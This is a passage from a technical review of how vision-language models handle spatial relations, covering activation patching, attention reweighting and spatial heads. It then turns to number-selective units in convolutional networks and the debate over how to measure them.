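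A model can also answer from information that it normally doesn't use. Salazar and colleagues replaced the image with random noise and set the activations at the words to their values from a run with the real photograph. The model still named the object correctly in 82% of cases. The activations at the words thus contain a copy of the object's identity, which the model doesn't use as long as the image supplies it.

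For the same reason, blocking a route can be misleading. When the researchers stopped the last token from attending to the image, accuracy changed by less than 4 percentage points on every task. When they stopped the question's words from attending to the image, accuracy on relations in photographs fell by 35 points, which confirms that the step from the image to the words is important. But stopping the last token from attending to the question's words lowered accuracy by only 1.5 points. The information may pass through the special tokens between the question and the answer, which the researchers left unblocked, or the model may have switched back to using the image. The evidence is therefore stronger for the step from the image to the words than for the step from the words to the answer.

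### Which object is the target

Besides knowing where both objects are, the model has to register which one is being located, called the target, and which one serves as the reference. "Is the dog left of the cat?" and "Is the cat left of the dog?" involve the same two places but have opposite answers.

Song, Paperno and Gatt (2026), in *Who Is Left of Whom?*, express the comparison as a score:

*m* = (*h*(target) − *h*(reference))·*v*

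Here *h* is the activation at each object's name, minus the average for objects with the same colour and shape. The vector *v* is the direction from left to right. If the dog is at −1 along this direction and the cat is at +1, a question about the dog gives −1 − 1 = −2, which means left. A question about the cat gives 1 − (−1) = 2, which means right.

They tested LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B, InternVL3.5-8B and Pixtral-12B on synthetic scenes. To check whether the positions encoded at the object names come from the image tokens, they replaced all the image tokens with those from a scene in which the two objects were swapped. In later layers, the score *m* moved towards the swapped layout. The answer reversed in 63% of cases for LLaVA, 69% for InternVL and 51% for Pixtral, averaged over the layers in which they made the replacement. This experiment links the encoder's signal to the spatial identifiers.

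Replacing only the two objects and their strips reversed the answer in 34%, 12% and 5% of cases. These averages understate both effects because they include late layers, where image tokens no longer affect the answer. Even so, the strips don't contain all the relevant information in these models.

When Song and colleagues swapped the identifiers at the two names, the answer reversed in up to 75%, 94% and 88% of cases at the best layer in the three vision-language models. The swap also worked when the scene was described in text with no image. In the text-only language models that the three systems were built from, it reversed up to 47%, 65% and 46% of answers. Vision-language models may therefore reuse a way of comparing positions that their language models had learned from text.

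To isolate the roles, the researchers compared each object's name when it was the target with the same name when it was the reference:

*d* = mean of [*h*(name as target) − *h*(name as reference)]

They averaged over two phrasings, one with the target first and one with the reference first, to cancel out the effect of word order. Subtracting *d* from the target and adding it to the reference weakened the correct answer more than doing the same with random directions of equal length, mainly in the early and middle layers. The model therefore uses this direction to distinguish the target from the reference.

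Strengthening the role signal should then correct some errors. The researchers added *d* at the target's name and subtracted it at the reference's, using a layer and strength chosen on synthetic scenes. They measured how often each model correctly answered both a What's Up question and the same question with the two objects' roles swapped. This share rose from 70.6% to 73.9% in LLaVA, from 69.1% to 72.3% in Pixtral, and from 96.1% to 96.6% in InternVL. The small gains suggest that a weak role signal causes only a few of the errors, unless *d* captures just part of how the models represent roles.

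### How well recent models do

Newer open models do very well on the controlled photographs. On the four-choice left-right questions in the first part of What's Up, Cui, Yang and colleagues measured 85.0% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 95.1% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 98.1% for InternVL3-2B and 99.0% for Qwen3-VL-4B.

Scores on everyday photographs depend heavily on how the question is asked. In tests by Cui, Prakash and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 434 of 440 COCO-spatial questions (98.6%) correctly with the two options in both orders. Salazar and colleagues report 76.8% for Qwen3-VL-4B on the same collection. Their version asks where one object is relative to the other and accepts only one of four answers (left, right, above or below). If a dog is both above a cat and to its left, the model can give a true answer and still be marked wrong. The two-option version avoids this because it asks about only one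 axis.

On the VSR collection of photographs, with six possible directions, Qwen3-VL-4B scored 69.5%. Part of that shortfall may have the same cause.

Qwen3-VL-8B makes only six errors on COCO-spatial, which leaves little to study, so the explanations of errors come from older or smaller models.

### Where the errors arise

Kang and colleagues examined the wrong answers of LLaVA-1.5-7B and Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on COCO-spatial. They calculated the two objects' positions from the activations at the objects' names and compared them with the true positions. In both models, the calculated positions were wrong more often when the answer was wrong. The later layers had thus produced answers that fit the incorrect positions they received, and the error arose earlier in the model.

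To find out how much earlier, the researchers blurred either the object in the question or other parts of the photograph. Blurring elsewhere affected LLaVA's wrong answers more than its right ones, and they conclude that its encoder had failed to detect the object. Llama showed no such difference, so they suspect that its errors arise in the transfer from image to words. Both conclusions are preliminary. Sensitivity to the wrong region could also arise if the encoder represents the dog correctly but the language model attends to another part of the image.

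They also trained the last layers of Qwen2-VL-2B's encoder on synthetic scenes, with and without an extra penalty for wrong spatial identifiers. After 3,200 steps, accuracy on COCO-spatial rose from 77% to 91% with the penalty and to 85% without it. A better encoder can therefore correct many errors, at least in this small model. In SpatialLadder, however, the whole gain from spatial training came from the language model.

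Errors in newer models show a different pattern. Cui, Yang and colleagues found that 64% to 93% of the wrong answers from Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3-2B stayed the same when the question swapped the two objects. Since there are only two options, a wrong answer becomes correct if it stays the same after the swap. A model that had registered the layout the wrong way round would get both questions wrong, which happened in the remaining 7% to 36% of errors. Most errors therefore don't come from a reversed layout. With random guessing, half of the wrong answers would stay the same.

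A preference for one word can explain only some of these errors. Overall, 64% of them matched the answer the same model gave for a blank grey image. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which favours "left", 93% of the incorrect left-right answers matched the blank-image answer, compared with 63% of the correct ones. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the figures were 66% and 50%. In InternVL3-2B, and for up-down answers in general, errors were no more likely than correct answers to match the blank-image answer, so a fixed preference can't account for those errors.

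A model that ignores the reference object and answers only from the target's position in the image would produce the same pattern when, for example, the dog and the cat are both in the left half of the photograph. It would answer "left" whichever animal the question asks about.

Gemma-3-4b can clearly lose track of the objects' roles. When Cui, Prakash and colleagues had it reason in words before answering, it often described the scene correctly and then answered for the wrong object. In one case, it wrote that the giraffe was above the bird, then answered "above" when asked where the bird was. Reasoning in words made 44% of its previously correct answers on COCO-spatial wrong.

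The stage that fails may also depend on the relation. *Decodable Is Not Grounded* by Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026), as summarised by Cui, Yang and colleagues, tested 14 models with blank images. Left-right answers depended on the image in every capable model. Answers about above and below mostly followed prior expectations, except in simple tabletop scenes with one object on or under another. Depth could be decoded from the models' internal vectors, but the models applied it in the wrong direction, an error that resembles the link between "above" and "front" in LLaVA. For depth, then, the failure comes when the model uses the information.

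In older and smaller models, such as LLaVA-1.5-7B, most errors seem to come from the encoder or the transfer to words. In Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3-2B, more errors seem to arise when the model connects a relation to the two objects in the question. This comparison is uncertain because the researchers used different tests on different models. The patching experiments of Salazar and colleagues and Song and colleagues don't settle it either, because they include only pairs of questions that the model answered correctly, and so trace how it reaches a right answer. To locate the failures directly, researchers would have to take one model's wrong answers and, for each, check the encoder's order signal, the identifiers at both names and the roles.

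## Looking in the wrong place: attention as the cause of spatial errors

If a model looking for a mug in a photograph attends to a lamp instead, every later step uses the lamp's location. In *Why Is Spatial Reasoning Hard for VLMs?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue that such misdirected attention causes many spatial errors. They corrected many of LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-1.6's wrong answers by changing only the attention scores.

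### Where LLaVA's attention goes

On What's Up, image tokens made up about 90% of LLaVA-1.5's input but received only about 10% of the attention. An average text token therefore got about 81 times as much attention as an average image token. Qi and colleagues would attribute this imbalance to the length of the image vectors. Part of it may be unrelated to images, because language models tend to direct a lot of attention to the first few tokens of any input.

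When Chen and colleagues increased attention to the whole image, accuracy fell from 60.3% to 56.7% on the first part of What's Up and from 73.1% to 70.9% on the second.

Whether the attention fell on the right objects mattered more. The researchers located the objects with YOLO, an object detector, and measured how much the attention in each layer overlapped with them. They calculated an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has more overlap than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means that overlap does not predict correctness. On the first part of What's Up, the AUROC was 0.52 in layer 1, 0.78 in layer 10, 0.95 in layer 17 and 0.77 in layer 32. The peak is in the range of layers where Neo and colleagues had found that LLaVA-1.5's last token takes information from an object's tokens, so overlap predicts correctness best roughly where it should matter. The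 AUROC was modest in some other comparisons, which Chen and colleagues attributed largely to YOLO's mistakes.

*Focusing by Contrastive Attention* (2025) describes a related pattern in Qwen2.5-VL-3B when it answers questions about writing in photographs. In cluttered scenes, the model's attention stayed spread out even in deep layers, and the paper links this spread to errors.

### Sharpening and flattening

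Chen and colleagues change the scores that a head computes before it turns them into weights. They multiply the score *s* of every image token by a coefficient *α*:

*s*′ = *αs*

The scores of text tokens stay the same. The change applies only to attention from the last input token and uses the same coefficient in every head and layer.

Suppose an image has three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0. Each token's weight is *e* raised to its score, divided by the sum of these exponentials for all three tokens.

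| Coefficient | Score 2 | Score 1 | Score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |
| 1 (no change) | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |

A coefficient above 1 sharpens the attention and one below 1 flattens it, but the tokens' ranking by attention never changes. If the lamp has the highest score, flattening keeps it highest but lets the mug contribute more. That may be enough to change where later layers attend. In Chen and colleagues' examples from layer 17, flattening moved the focus considerably, while sharpening mostly reinforced it.

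The simpler version of the method, ScalingVis, uses one coefficient for a collection of questions. The other, AdaptVis, chooses between two coefficients according to the model's confidence, which is the probability it assigns to its own output. AdaptVis flattens the attention when confidence is below a threshold *β* and sharpens it when confidence is above *β*. The reasoning is that a confident model is probably attending to roughly the right place and needs only more precision, while an unsure one should attend to more of the image. LLaVA was more confident and more accurate about left and right than about other relations, and its training data also mention left and right more often.

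The table gives accuracy without any change, with one coefficient, and with the confidence-dependent choice. "One object" means questions about an object's place in the image. Visual Genome is another collection of everyday photographs.

| Questions | LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| What's Up, first part | 60.3% → 64.5% → 84.9% | 48.2% → 97.0% → 98.2% |
| What's Up, second part | 73.1% → 75.2% → 83.8% | 63.0% → 73.4% → 73.4% |
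| COCO, one object | 53.0% → 53.6% → 53.6% | 59.7% → 63.1% → 63.1% |
| COCO, two objects | 58.2% → 59.4% → 59.9% | 41.8% → 47.7% → 47.7% |
| Visual Genome, one object | 35.9% → 42.7% → 42.7% | 31.6% → 38.2% → 35.2% |
| Visual Genome, two objects | 40.8% → 48.1% → 48.1% | 7.3% → 14.6% → 17.2% |
| VSR | 62.4% → 64.9% → 65.0% | 58.8% → 59.1% → 62.7% |

The 50-point gain that Chen and colleagues highlight comes from LLaVA-1.6 on the first part of What's Up. One fixed coefficient accounts for 48.8 of those points, so the confidence rule added almost nothing there. The rule clearly helped only LLaVA-1.5 on the controlled What's Up photographs. On everyday photographs, gains were mostly under 8 points.

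The 98.2% is also hard to reconcile with the paper's score of 57.0% for sets of photographs. What's Up groups its photographs into sets of four, with the same two objects in each of the four relations, and a set counts as correct only if all four answers are correct. If 98.2% of the individual answers are correct, at least 92.8% of the sets should be too, because each wrong answer can affect only one set. The two scores must cover different photographs or treat incomplete sets differently.

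Chen and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each collection, using a random 20% of its questions. They chose the coefficients from 0.5, 0.8, 1.2, 1.5 and 2.0, and for What's Up they varied the threshold in steps of 0.05. They also tried a single setting for LLaVA-1.5 across four collections, with coefficients of 0.5 and 1.2 and a threshold of 0.3. With these settings, accuracy on the first part of What's Up was 60.3%, the same as without the method. It rose by 3.4 points on the second part and by about 1 point on the two COCO collections. They take this as a sign that the method generalises, but the 24.6-point gain disappeared. They acknowledge in their appendix that the best settings vary with the collection and the prompt.

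Others have tried attention interventions on counting, as in *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* (2026).

### A few spatial heads

AdaptVis treats all attention heads alike, but some may matter far more than others for spatial questions. To find those heads, *Attention in Space* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) broke 1,142 spatial questions into 3,759 steps. For a question about whether a dog is facing a horse, the steps include finding the animals, working out which way the dog's head points and checking whether the horse is in that direction. OpenAI's o4-mini drafted the steps, and human annotators checked them and labelled each with one or more of eight functions, such as object recognition, spatial perception and relational reasoning.

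The researchers trained a classifier to predict a step's function from the outputs of all the attention heads, and scored each head by how much it contributed to the prediction. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fewer than 1% of heads had a noticeable score for spatial perception. Nearly silencing these heads left the model with 53.4% accuracy on the spatial-perception steps, compared with 75.9% after silencing the same number of random heads.

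A second test is harder to interpret. Silencing the spatial heads cut Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on 200 VSR questions from 62.5% to 21.8%. VSR asks whether a statement is true or false, so a model that had lost only spatial information should still score about 50% by guessing. The damage was evidently more general, and this test did not include silencing random heads for comparison.

Strengthening the heads had little effect. When Ma, Yang and colleagues shifted the heads' outputs towards their average on correct answers, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on VSR rose to 63.7%, but on three other sets of 200 questions each it gained less than one point, or fewer than two questions. Marking the objects with boxes and masks helped more, raising InternVL3-2B's score on spatial-perception steps from 56.8% to 68.6%. The researchers interpret this as activating latent spatial heads, but the marks also give the model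 the objects' locations.

*ScAle* (Chowdhury, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2026) uses training to choose which parts of a model to strengthen. It freezes the model and trains only about 1,000 numbers, which scale the outputs of attention and feed-forward parts at the last token. Accuracy rose by up to 134.1% in relative terms, which would, for example, take a model from 30% to about 70%. Scaling a head's output changes the size of its contribution but not where that head attends, although later layers may attend differently as a result. Spatial accuracy can therefore improve substantially without first correcting the attention. Because the training uses correct answers, the learned scaling may also reflect which answers are likely in a given benchmark.

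### Attention weight and influence

A token can receive a high attention weight and still have little influence. A head multiplies each token's value vector by its weight, so a weight of 0.6 on a vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.06, while a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 2 adds one of length 0.2. Later layers may also not use the head's output.

*Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026) looked for a link between the shape of attention and correctness in LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B. Over 3,090 questions, the correlation with correctness was −0.012 for the spread of attention and 0.001 for the number of clusters it formed. Yet masking the 30% of patches with the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 points in LLaVA and 11.3 in PaliGemma, so the models do use what they attend to. Spread and cluster count don't measure whether attention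 is on the right object, and many of the questions were not about spatial relations. The correlations therefore rule out tight focus as a general sign of a correct answer, but they do not contradict the overlap result.

Attention can also be in the right place when the answer is wrong. *Seeing but Not Believing* reports that this happens often in the major model families. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) examined 100 errors LLaVA-1.5 made about whether an object was present. Attention was tightly focused on the relevant object in about 15% of them, so poor attention could still have contributed to most of the errors.

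Even when stray attention accompanies errors, both may have an earlier cause. Kang and colleagues concluded that in many of LLaVA-1.5's errors the encoder had failed to detect the object. If the tokens over a mug contain no mug-like features, an attention head that responds to those features will give the tokens low scores, and the stray attention would then be a result of the encoder's failure.

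### Other reasons why reweighting might help

Multiplying the image scores sharpens or flattens attention within the image, but it also changes how attention is split between image and text. Suppose a text token with a score of 3 joins the three image tokens in the example. The image then gets 36% of the attention normally, 76% with a coefficient of 2 and 21% with 0.5. With negative scores, the shift can go the other way. Chen and colleagues showed that more attention to the image reduces accuracy, but they don't report testing less. Some of the benefit of flattening could come from this change in the split.

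LLaVA is less confident about "on" and "under" than about "left" and "right", so a confidence threshold meant to detect poor attention also partly sorts questions by their correct answer. Flattening the attention might help by weakening a preference for certain answer words, regardless of where the model attends.

Such preferences can be very strong. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias*, rendered scenes of two objects and found that a model could choose correctly between "left" and "right", but switch to "behind" when that was added as a third option. They selected 55 extreme cases from seven models, including LLaVA-1.5-7B. In each case, the model was always right with two options, and its accuracy fell by at least 80 points with three. They counted a question as correct only if the model got it right with the options in every order.

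In these cases, the attention maps with two and three options were almost identical, with an average correlation of 0.978. When the model chose the wrong word, a linear probe on the last token still identified the true relation 99.8% of the time. Adding the spatial word as a third option lowered accuracy by 97.8 points, while adding an irrelevant word such as "violin" lowered it by 16.7. Retraining just the language model on synthetic scenes improved What's Up scores by up to 68 points.

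Changing the set of words can thus produce a spatial error even while attention stays on the right objects. It is less clear how common this is, because Ma, Liu and colleagues chose cases that the models could already solve with two options, so attention must have been good enough in those cases.

### Blocking the objects' own tokens

Liu and colleagues tested how much a model depends on the objects' tokens. They asked each model to draw a box around each object in 614 What's Up photographs and, as a separate task, to choose the relation between the objects from four options. In one experiment, they replaced the tokens over one object with an average image vector. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with the success rate for boxes averaged over three levels of strictness.

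| Tokens replaced | Box around target | Box around reference | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 86.6% | 96.1% |
| Target | 19.6% | 86.3% | 94.8% |
| Target and a one-token margin | 2.6% | 84.7% | 89.7% |
| Reference | 84.3% | 25.6% | 95.8% |
| Reference and a one-token margin | 83.3% | 4.3% | 92.8% |

Replacing an object's tokens ruined the model's bounding box for that object but barely affected its answer about the spatial relation. One likely reason is that background tokens also carry the layout. Another is that the researchers replaced only one object at a time, and in a photograph of two objects, the position of the remaining one may be enough to infer the relation.

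Next, they left the tokens intact and stopped every token after the image from attending to the image tokens covering the objects, four layers at a time. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, this harmed the predicted boxes most in layers 16 to 19, while relation accuracy stayed fairly stable in most groups of layers. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the boxes depended most on layers 16 to 23, but blocking some early and middle layers also affected relation accuracy. Blocking all layers at once badly harmed both tasks. LLaVA's boxes failed almost completely, and its relation accuracy fell towards chance.

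The two tasks also rely on largely different heads. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, two of the ten heads with the strongest effect on each task were the same. Among the top fifty, three were the same, which is about the overlap expected between two random sets of fifty from the model's 784 heads. However, disabling the heads most important for boxes also reduced relation accuracy considerably, so the tasks probably share some earlier processing.

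These experiments are evidence against the idea that a model must pinpoint both objects before it can relate them. Misplaced attention could still cause spatial errors, because the model may only need to attend to roughly the right area in some of the layers. The damage from blocking every layer supports this weaker claim.

Its defenders can also object to the choice of models. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answers 96% of the relation questions correctly, so its results show how correct answers survive damage but little about why LLaVA makes errors. LLaVA-1.5-7B would be the natural test, but it scored 24.8% in this experiment, the same as guessing, so its accuracy could not meaningfully drop. Chen and colleagues had measured 60% and 73% for LLaVA-1.5 on the two parts of What's Up, so the prompt or the scoring must make a large difference.

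Finally, the attention that determines the answer may come from tokens other than the last one, which is the only one whose attention AdaptVis changes. Salazar and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-4B determines spatial relations through the question's words. If LLaVA does the same, the attention that matters comes from words such as "mug" and "plate", and AdaptVis's successes and failures don't properly test its effect. Veikherman and colleagues corrected some errors by making text tokens attend to the right object, but their questions were about colour, material and shape.

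## Number-selective units in networks never taught to count

To answer "How many cups are there?" at a glance, a vision-language model needs a signal that varies with numerosity, the number of items in a scene. Researchers have reported such signals in vision networks trained only to name objects, and even in networks with random weights. Most of these networks are much smaller than a vision-language model and produce no text, so the experiments suggest what a vision encoder might supply but don't show what a language model does with it.

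### Preferred numbers and Weber's law

In monkeys, crows and people, neuroscientists have recorded single neurons that respond most strongly to a particular number of items. A neuron whose preferred number is four fires most for four dots, a little less for three or five, and hardly at all for twenty. *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* notes that several vertebrate species have such neurons without any training on numbers.

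The other signature is that tuning widens as the preferred number grows. This fits Weber's law, which states that the smallest noticeable difference between two quantities is proportional to their size, so telling 20 dots from 25 is about as hard as telling 8 from 10. A simple formula produces both signatures:

response = exp(−(log₂ *n* − log₂ *p*)² / 2*σ*²)

*n* is the number of dots, *p* is the preferred number, and *σ* is the same for every neuron. With *σ* = 1, a neuron that prefers 4 dots responds to either 2 or 8 dots at 61% of its maximum. A neuron that prefers 16 responds at that level to either 8 or 32. The two curves are equally wide on a logarithmic scale, but on a linear scale the distance between these 61% points is 6 dots for the first and 24 for the second.

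### Dots shown to an object-recognition network

In *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019) looked for both signatures in a convolutional network, which slides small filters over an image and records how well each filter fits at each place. They trained it to sort 1.2 million photographs into 1,000 object categories, and it classified 49.9% of new photographs correctly. They then removed the part that names the object and showed patterns of 1 to 30 dots to the rest of the network.

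More dots usually cover more area, so a unit that responds to the amount of white in the image could be mistaken for a number detector. The researchers therefore used three sets of images. In the first set, the dots were all about the same size. In the second, the dots' total area and the average distance between them stayed constant. The third contained various shapes, spread over a region with the same outline in every image. Each set had seven images for each of 16 numbers, making 336 images in total.

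For each unit in the last layer, a two-way analysis of variance tested whether the response varied with the number of dots, or with which set the image came from, by more than the scatter among similar images would explain. A unit counted as number-selective if number had a significant effect (*p* < 0.01) and the set neither had a significant effect nor altered the effect of number. Of 37,632 units, 3,601 (9.6%) passed.

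Those of these units that preferred larger numbers had wider tuning curves on a linear scale, but the widths were about constant on a logarithmic scale. Square-root and cube-root scales fitted the curves about as well as the logarithmic one, so the result supports a compressed scale but not specifically a logarithmic one. About a third of the units preferred 1 or 30, the ends of the range, where it is hard to distinguish a true peak from a response that simply falls or rises with number.

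The researchers also trained a small network to judge, from the selective units' responses alone, whether two images had the same number of dots. It was right for 81% of new pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. As in people and animals, errors were more common when the numbers were close and, for a given difference, when they were large. Unequal numbers differed by about 30% or more, so the task never required telling 20 dots from 21. When the network was wrong, the units' response to their preferred number averaged 91% of its level in correct trials. This links the units to the judgement, but the small network received no input from other units, so the experiment can't show whether the selective ones were more useful than the rest.

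### Number signals without labels or training

Ivilin Stoianov and Marco Zorzi had already found a different number signal in 2012, using a generative network. *An emergentist perspective on the origin of number sense* explains that such a network builds an internal model of its input without labels or feedback. *Numerosities and Other Magnitudes in the Brains* reports that Stoianov and Zorzi trained theirs on 51,200 images with up to 32 objects, and that the responses of some units came to vary steadily with number. This kind of signal, called a summation code, represents number without any unit being tuned to a particular number.

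In *Perception of visual numerosity in humans and machines* (Testolin, Dolfi and colleagues, 2019), Zorzi's group had 40 people and 144 networks of this kind judge which of two images had more dots. After one pass through the training images, the networks' choices followed the dots' total perimeter more closely than their number, but after 200 passes number had the most influence. The networks' Weber fraction, which is lower for finer discrimination, fell from 0.32 to 0.22, a change within the range seen during childhood. Number also had the most influence on people's choices, but the size or spacing of the dots biased all but five of the 40 people.

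In 2021, Gwangsu Kim and colleagues reported number-selective units in an untrained network. An earlier abstract from the same group, *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2020), describes how they made such a network. They took AlexNet, a convolutional network trained on photographs, and randomly shuffled the weights within each convolutional layer. This destroys the learned filters but keeps the set of weight values that training produced. Later studies also found number-selective units in networks with freshly drawn random weights, so the units don't depend on those trained values.

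KAIST, the group's university, attributes the result to the statistical structure of the connections between layers. Kim and colleagues proposed that tuned units arise when they combine inputs from units whose responses rise with number and units whose responses fall. Suppose that for *n* dots, one unit outputs 2*n* up to eight dots and 16 beyond that, and another outputs 30 − *n*. A later unit that adds them gives 31 for one dot, 38 for eight and 16 for thirty, so it responds most strongly to eight, although neither input is tuned to eight.

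Nasr and colleagues had argued against this route because the tuned units remained when they switched off all summation units. But they counted a unit as a summation unit only if it had passed the test for number selectivity. Units whose output rises with number but also depends on dot size were therefore left on, and could still have provided the inputs from which the tuned units are built.

### The sample-size criticism

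Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, argued that the number-selective units were a product of using too few images. They repeated the analysis on the object-recognition network with 5 to 100 images for each number in each set. The original study had used seven images and found 9.6% of units selective. That share fell to about 2% with 20 images and to zero with 80. In an untrained network, 12.8% of units were selective with seven images, and this share also fell sharply with more images.

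Chance explains some of the original 9.6%, but probably not most of it. If no unit responded to number, a threshold of 0.01 would still let about 1% of them, or 376 units, pass the number part of the test. All units receive the same images, so a chance feature of the images could affect many units together and raise that figure. Even so, the original 9.6% is 3,601 units, nearly ten times 376.

The other part of the rule, that a unit must show *no* significant effect of the image set, matters more because a test with few images can easily miss such an effect. Suppose a unit's average response differs between two sets by a fifth of its normal scatter from image to image. With seven images per condition, each set has 112 images, and the difference is about 1.5 standard errors, short of the 2.6 needed for significance. With 80 images per condition, the same difference is about 5 standard errors,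 so the unit fails even though its behaviour hasn't changed.

This supports Zhang and Wu's doubt that the units respond to number alone. It also gives defenders an answer, because with enough images the rule rejects a unit for even a slight dependence on size or spacing, and few biological neurons would be likely to pass. A better rule would compare how strongly a unit responds to number with how strongly it responds to size or spacing.

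Zhang and Wu's second experiment shows that the rule is a poor measure of ability. They trained the same kind of network to name the number of dots, and it was 95.6% accurate on images like those in training. On images with 50% more variation in dot size, the share of selective units fell to zero with 100 images per condition, but the network was still 64.2% accurate, compared with 6% for guessing among 16 numbers.

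Defenders can also cite an intervention from the study of numerosity zero, where removing the units tuned to empty displays specifically impaired the network's judgements about zero. This is better evidence than a significance test that the units have a function, though it concerns only one number.

Training on photographs and testing on dots might have hidden some number-selective units. In *CNNs Generalize Numerosity Across Naturalistic Stimuli Without Single-Unit Selectivity*, Brandes, Groot and Alhama (2025) removed this mismatch by using rendered everyday objects for both, with 16,000 test images. In the network trained on objects, only 0.39% of units passed the test for number selectivity. In a network trained on number, 0.05% passed, yet the network classified numbers well and generalized partly to unfamiliar objects. They conclude that number is probably spread over many units, none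 of which has to be selective by itself.

Brandes and colleagues could decode little about number from their object-trained network. Chapalain, Thirion and Eger (2024), in *Trained deep neural network models of the ventral visual pathway encode numerosity*, had more success with photorealistic scenes, possibly because their task used six widely spaced numbers, while Brandes and colleagues used 16 close ones. According to Brandes and colleagues, decoding in the 2024 study improved when the number-selective units were left out. *Visual number sense for real-world scenes shared by deep neural networks* reports a population code for number in AlexNet that depended on training with photographs.

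### Separating number from proportion

If the code for number is spread over many units, the share of selective units may be the wrong measure. *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared AlexNet before and after training on photographs. Training made little difference on two measures. By the usual test, 7.7% of units were selective in the untrained network and 5.7% in the trained one. A linear classifier that used 256 of these units to judge which of two images had more dots scored 84.5% before training and 85.4% after.

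The trained and untrained networks differed mainly when two quantities conflicted. The images now contained white and black dots, and a new classifier had to choose which of two images had the higher proportion of white. An image with 4 white dots and 2 black ones has a higher proportion of white than an image with 5 of each (two thirds against one half), but it has fewer white dots. On such pairs, the untrained network scored 49.9% and the trained one 60.6%. When the same image had both the higher proportion and more white dots, the scores were 76.9% and 78.9%.

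This result concerns judgements of proportion. When the task was instead to find the image with more dots in total, and the two images differed by a single dot, training raised accuracy from 58.4% to 68.1% when proportion favoured the wrong image, and from 57.4% to 71.3% when it favoured the right one. Training therefore seems to have improved fine discrimination of number in general, with no special benefit when number and proportion conflicted.

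Cho and colleagues explain the improvement by how the network arranges the two quantities. They averaged its responses for each total number of dots, whatever the proportion, and used principal component analysis to find the main direction along which these averages vary. They did the same for proportion, keeping two directions in AlexNet. Each set of directions spans a subspace. If *u* and *v* are the closest pair of directions of length one in the two subspaces, the angle between the subspaces is

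*θ* = arccos |*u*·*v*|

A change in proportion has no effect along the number direction when the angle *θ* between that direction and the proportion subspace is 90 degrees, but number and proportion are easy to confuse when *θ* is small. A readout that ignores the proportion subspace keeps only a fraction sin *θ* of the number direction's length. In AlexNet, *θ* rose from 5.8 degrees before training to 31.6 degrees after it, so this fraction grew from 10% to 52%.

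The second measure is overlap. For every combination of white and black dots, the responses form a cloud of points, because the dots differ in size and place from image to image. If two clouds in one dimension have the same spread *σ* and their centres lie a distance *d* apart, their overlap is

exp(−*d*² / 8*σ*²)

The formula gives 1 for identical clouds, 0.61 for clouds whose centres are two spreads apart, and 0.14 for clouds whose centres are four spreads apart. Cho and colleagues used the multidimensional version and averaged the results over all pairs of combinations.

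Training increased the angle and reduced the overlap in all twelve architectures tested. The table shows four of them before and after training. ResNet-50 is another convolutional network, ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, and UniCL Swin-T is an encoder trained with text. The last column gives accuracy in naming the exact total from 1 to 30.

| Network | Proportion, conflicting pairs | Angle | Overlap | Exact number |
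|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 49.9% → 60.6% | 5.8° → 31.6° | 0.28 → 0.08 | 21.4% → 29.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 49.9% → 82.4% | 0.4° → 24.9° | 0.69 → 0.11 | 16.6% → 27.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | 61.9% → 95.0% | 17.8° → 20.6° | 0.19 → 0.07 | 5.9% → 31.4% |
| UniCL Swin-T | 58.8% → 61.3% | 18.1° → 18.8° | 0.25 → 0.15 | 6.2% → 30.2% |

The angle can't be the whole explanation, because it barely changed in ViT-B/16, which improved by 33 points on the conflicting pairs. Of the twelve encoders, the one trained with text gained least in both angle and conflict accuracy, but it was the only one of its kind in the study.

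To test each measure separately, the researchers edited the responses of all twelve trained networks. They bent the space of responses smoothly to change the angle by up to 15 degrees in either direction, with little change in overlap. To change the overlap alone, they moved each response *x* towards or away from the centre *μ* of its cloud, within the two subspaces:

*x*′ = *x* + (*a* − 1)*QQ*ᵀ(*x* − *μ*)

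*QQ*ᵀ keeps only the part of the difference that lies in the subspaces, and *a* ranged from 0.25 to 4. Setting *a* to 0.25 shrinks every cloud to a quarter of its width without moving its centre.

After each edit, they trained new linear decoders for number and proportion. They then erased the variation along one quantity's subspace and measured how much worse the other quantity's decoder became. A larger angle reduced this damage but hardly affected accuracy before the erasure, while more overlap lowered accuracy and increased the damage. A decoder can therefore read number accurately from a network and still depend heavily on the directions for proportion.

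Some of this follows from the geometry, because erasing proportion removes more of the number signal when the two subspaces lie closer together, and wider clouds are harder for any linear decoder to separate. The researchers also didn't repeat the conflict task after the edits, so the link between the angle and the conflict scores rests on comparisons between networks. One of those comparisons goes against that link. An AlexNet trained on random noise scored 72.5% on the conflicting pairs, compared with 60.6% after training on photographs, despite an angle of 1.6 degrees and a large overlap. The noise-trained network scored only 52.3% on the other pairs, so it hadn't learned to judge proportion well.

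The separation didn't require photographs or labels. AlexNet reached an angle of 58.3 degrees after training without labels on computer-generated patterns. Training on photographs with shuffled labels instead reduced the angle to 1.8 degrees.

### From estimates to exact counts

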